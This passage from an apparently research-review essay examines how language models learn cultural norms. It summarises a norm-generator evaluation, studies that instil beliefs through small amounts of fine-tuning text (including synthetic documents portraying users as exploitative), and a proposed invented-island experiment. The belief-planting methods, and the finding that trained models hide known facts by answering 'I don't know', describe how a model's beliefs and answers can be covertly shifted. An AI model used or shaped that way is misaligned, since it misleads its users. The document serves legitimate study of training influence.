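The training set covers 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, or about five for each. Anthropic's Claude turned them into 1,290 examples: 340 in which somebody is about to act, 340 in which somebody follows the norm, and 610 in which somebody breaks it. The researchers tested the generator on 526 examples built from 194 other norms and on three outside collections. A model from OpenAI compared each generated norm with a reference and rated the match from 0 to 4, and the researchers divided the rating by four.

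| Version of the generator | Held-out norms | SafeWorld | CultureBank | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.660 | 0.478 | 0.463 | 0.798 |
| Untrained, with similar training norms in the prompt | 0.690 | 0.443 | 0.495 | 0.792 |
| Untrained, with three worked examples in the prompt | 0.763 | 0.571 | 0.565 | 0.852 |
| Trained | 0.828 | 0.586 | 0.597 | 0.831 |

Training clearly improved the score on held-out norms, but it probably didn't teach the model many of them. Without any training, putting three worked examples in the prompt produced about 60% of that gain and did better than training on Moral Stories, a collection of general rather than national norms. Putting the most similar training norms in the prompt helped much less. If the model had mainly lacked the information in those norms, supplying them should have helped more than showing it good answers.

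Comparing model sizes supports the same conclusion. After training, a generator with 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.763 on the held-out norms, higher than the 0.724 that a 27-billion-parameter generator scored without training. The smaller model almost certainly doesn't know more customs than one over thirty times its size, so much of the score must depend on stating a norm in the expected form. The gap that remains between the two models after training may be a better measure of the difference in their knowledge. Training narrowed that gap from 0.32 to 0.09, with the larger model scoring 0.853.

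Two people also checked answers to 50 questions from SafeWorld without knowing which system had produced them. The answers contained a reference norm 51% of the time with no generator, 73% with the trained generator and 75% with the untrained generator given worked examples. With only 50 questions, the difference between the two generators is far too small to show which is better. Asking a model to state the norm before it answers seems to help, whether or not it has been trained to do so.

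These results don't show whether the gains reach countries that are absent from training. The researchers split the data by norm rather than by country, so the model may have trained on other Egyptian norms before being tested on a held-out one. The researchers acknowledge that some held-out norms may also paraphrase training norms. They could test whether the gains reach new countries by leaving every norm from, say, 25 countries out of training. If scores for those countries rose as much as scores for the rest, the training would have improved how the model states norms in general. If they rose much less, examples from the country itself would matter.

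Such a test would need a better yardstick than Ramezani and Xu's pooled correlation, such as cross-cultural accuracy.

### A few hundred reactions to a late bus

Two studies from October 2026 control the amount and content of training text more tightly. Both show that a small amount of text can change a model's attitude, though neither is about cultural norms.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from a theory in psychotherapy that one core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them. They fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 343 short reactions to everyday situations such as a late bus. All the reactions in a set came from one of six beliefs, though at most 1.2% of them named it.

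The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. Some questions were of kinds that the training had not covered, such as how a person explains events. On these, the models initially chose the reply matching a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Training on that belief raised its share by 14 to 24 percentage points. Training on neutral reactions to the same situations had no such effect.

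Models trained to react as if they were incapable also said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief, even on factual questions that both could answer. So fine-tuning can hide a fact a model has encoded, and something similar could happen to a norm.

The rest of the text also mattered. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the reactions with neutral ones, the model's preference for the target belief weakened. It weakened by a further 6 points when the replacements expressed a different belief. In very small models, text that contradicted the pronoun rule also undid it.

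The same sentences also had different effects depending on the setting. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the target belief gained 22 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts and 11 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Counting how many documents contain a norm would not capture this difference. A model may learn one thing from a story about a host who sets a present aside and another from an etiquette guide that tells hosts to do so.

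### One per cent of the training text

In the other study, *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed how a model's training text describes people who use AI. They wrote synthetic news articles, policy briefs and forum threads around 1,625 everyday tasks, in four versions that differ mainly in the users' motives. In one version, users mostly want to help others. In the second they want to exploit others, in the third they pursue legitimate goals of their own, and in the fourth they just want to finish the task. Each version has 12,358 training documents.

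They kept the total amount of text fixed and varied the share made up of documents about exploitation, with ordinary web text as the rest. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model three times at each of five shares (0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%). The model endorsed 13.3% of the claims that users are mostly exploitative when trained on web text alone, and 64.4% when the documents made up 1% of the text. If the 100% share corresponds to the whole set of documents, the 1% share is about as much text as 120 documents contain.

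Kumar and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The articles might have taught the model to imitate badly behaved AI systems, so the researchers wrote another set that avoided describing how the AI behaves. At a 1% share, this set had the same effect on beliefs. Training on text about misbehaving AI led the model to endorse only 7.8% of the claims about users. Accounts of misfortune that was nobody's fault didn't instil the belief, so unpleasant text in general wasn't the cause either.

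The model's behaviour changed differently from its endorsement. In one game, the model could send up to $10 to a stranger, who would receive three times the amount sent and might return some of it. The model sent an average of $4.38 at a 1% share and $3.51 at 100%. With the second set of documents, the figures were $5.41 and $4.88, even though endorsement at 1% was identical. A model can therefore come to endorse a claim about people without its behaviour changing to the same degree. Likewise, a model may need a different amount of text to follow an Indonesian custom in its advice than to describe it.

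These amounts of training data can't be used to estimate how much a rare norm would need. Every document in the study supports the same conclusion, which the model could already represent because ordinary web text is full of exploitative people. Training only had to make that view more prominent. To learn a rare custom, a model has to link a particular act to a particular society and distinguish that custom from those of neighbouring societies.

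The percentages are also shares of the data used in a short round of fine-tuning at the end of training. One per cent of a trillion-word pretraining corpus would be ten billion words, surely more than people have ever written about gift-giving in Indonesia.

### One training run, two learning curves

Researchers could answer the question directly by adding invented facts and invented norms to the same pretraining run, each in a known number of documents. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* did this with invented facts, but no published study appears to have included norms as well. The retraining experiments on OLMo 2 showed that researchers can change which documents a model receives and attribute the resulting difference to those documents.

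Facts and norms would have to be equally hard to learn in every other respect. Researchers could invent several thousand islands, then write documents stating that one island's main export is honey and others stating that a guest on another island should bring the host honey. The questions about the export and the gift could then offer the same four answers, such as honey, salt, wool and candles, so guessing would score 25% on each. The correct answers should vary at random between islands, and the documents about facts should match those about norms in length and style.

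At each level, 200 facts and 200 norms would appear in 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 documents each. Another 200 facts and 200 norms would never appear. The resulting 546,000 documents, at 300 words each, would make up less than 0.2% of a run of 100 billion words. With 200 questions, each point on the curve would be uncertain by at most about 7 percentage points either way.

The researchers could then fit the same S-shaped curve to facts and to norms:

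accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(a + b log₁₀ n)

- n is the number of documents that contain the fact or norm.
- a sets how well the model does after a single document.
- b sets how quickly accuracy rises with more documents.
- σ is the logistic function from the formula for scholarly references.

If norms follow the same rule as facts, both curves should have the same a and b. If b is the same but a is lower by d for norms, norms need 10^(d/b) times as many documents to reach the same accuracy. With b = 1 and d = 0.5, for example, a model would need about three times as many documents to learn what guests should bring as to learn what the island exports.

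These norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't infer them. To test inference, the researchers could add islands whose neighbours all share one custom, and leave that custom out of the documents about the islands themselves. A model that infers norms should do better than 25% on these islands. The researchers should run the same test with exports, because neighbouring islands might well produce the same goods.

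They would also need to ask in more than one way. A direct question would test whether the model can state the rule. A request for help packing for a visit to a friend on the island would test whether its advice follows the rule. The matching request for exports might be to plan the cargo space for a ship leaving the island's harbour. If norms and facts had the same learning curve on direct questions but norms fell behind facts on the requests, the model would be learning norms as easily as facts but using them less. Running both tests again after post-training, with and without reasoning, would show whether post-training widens the difference.

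The researchers should also repeat the run at several model sizes, since a very small model might produce two flat curves.

Little else in the training text conflicts with an invented custom about honey, so it is easier to learn than many real customs. Researchers could therefore invent another group of islands whose customs go against a common pattern, such as a rule that guests should arrive empty-handed. If a model needed ten times as many documents to learn that rule as it did to learn the one about honey, the number of documents about Indonesian presents would be a poor guide to what a model has learned about them, unless researchers also counted the stories in which hosts open presents in front of their guests.
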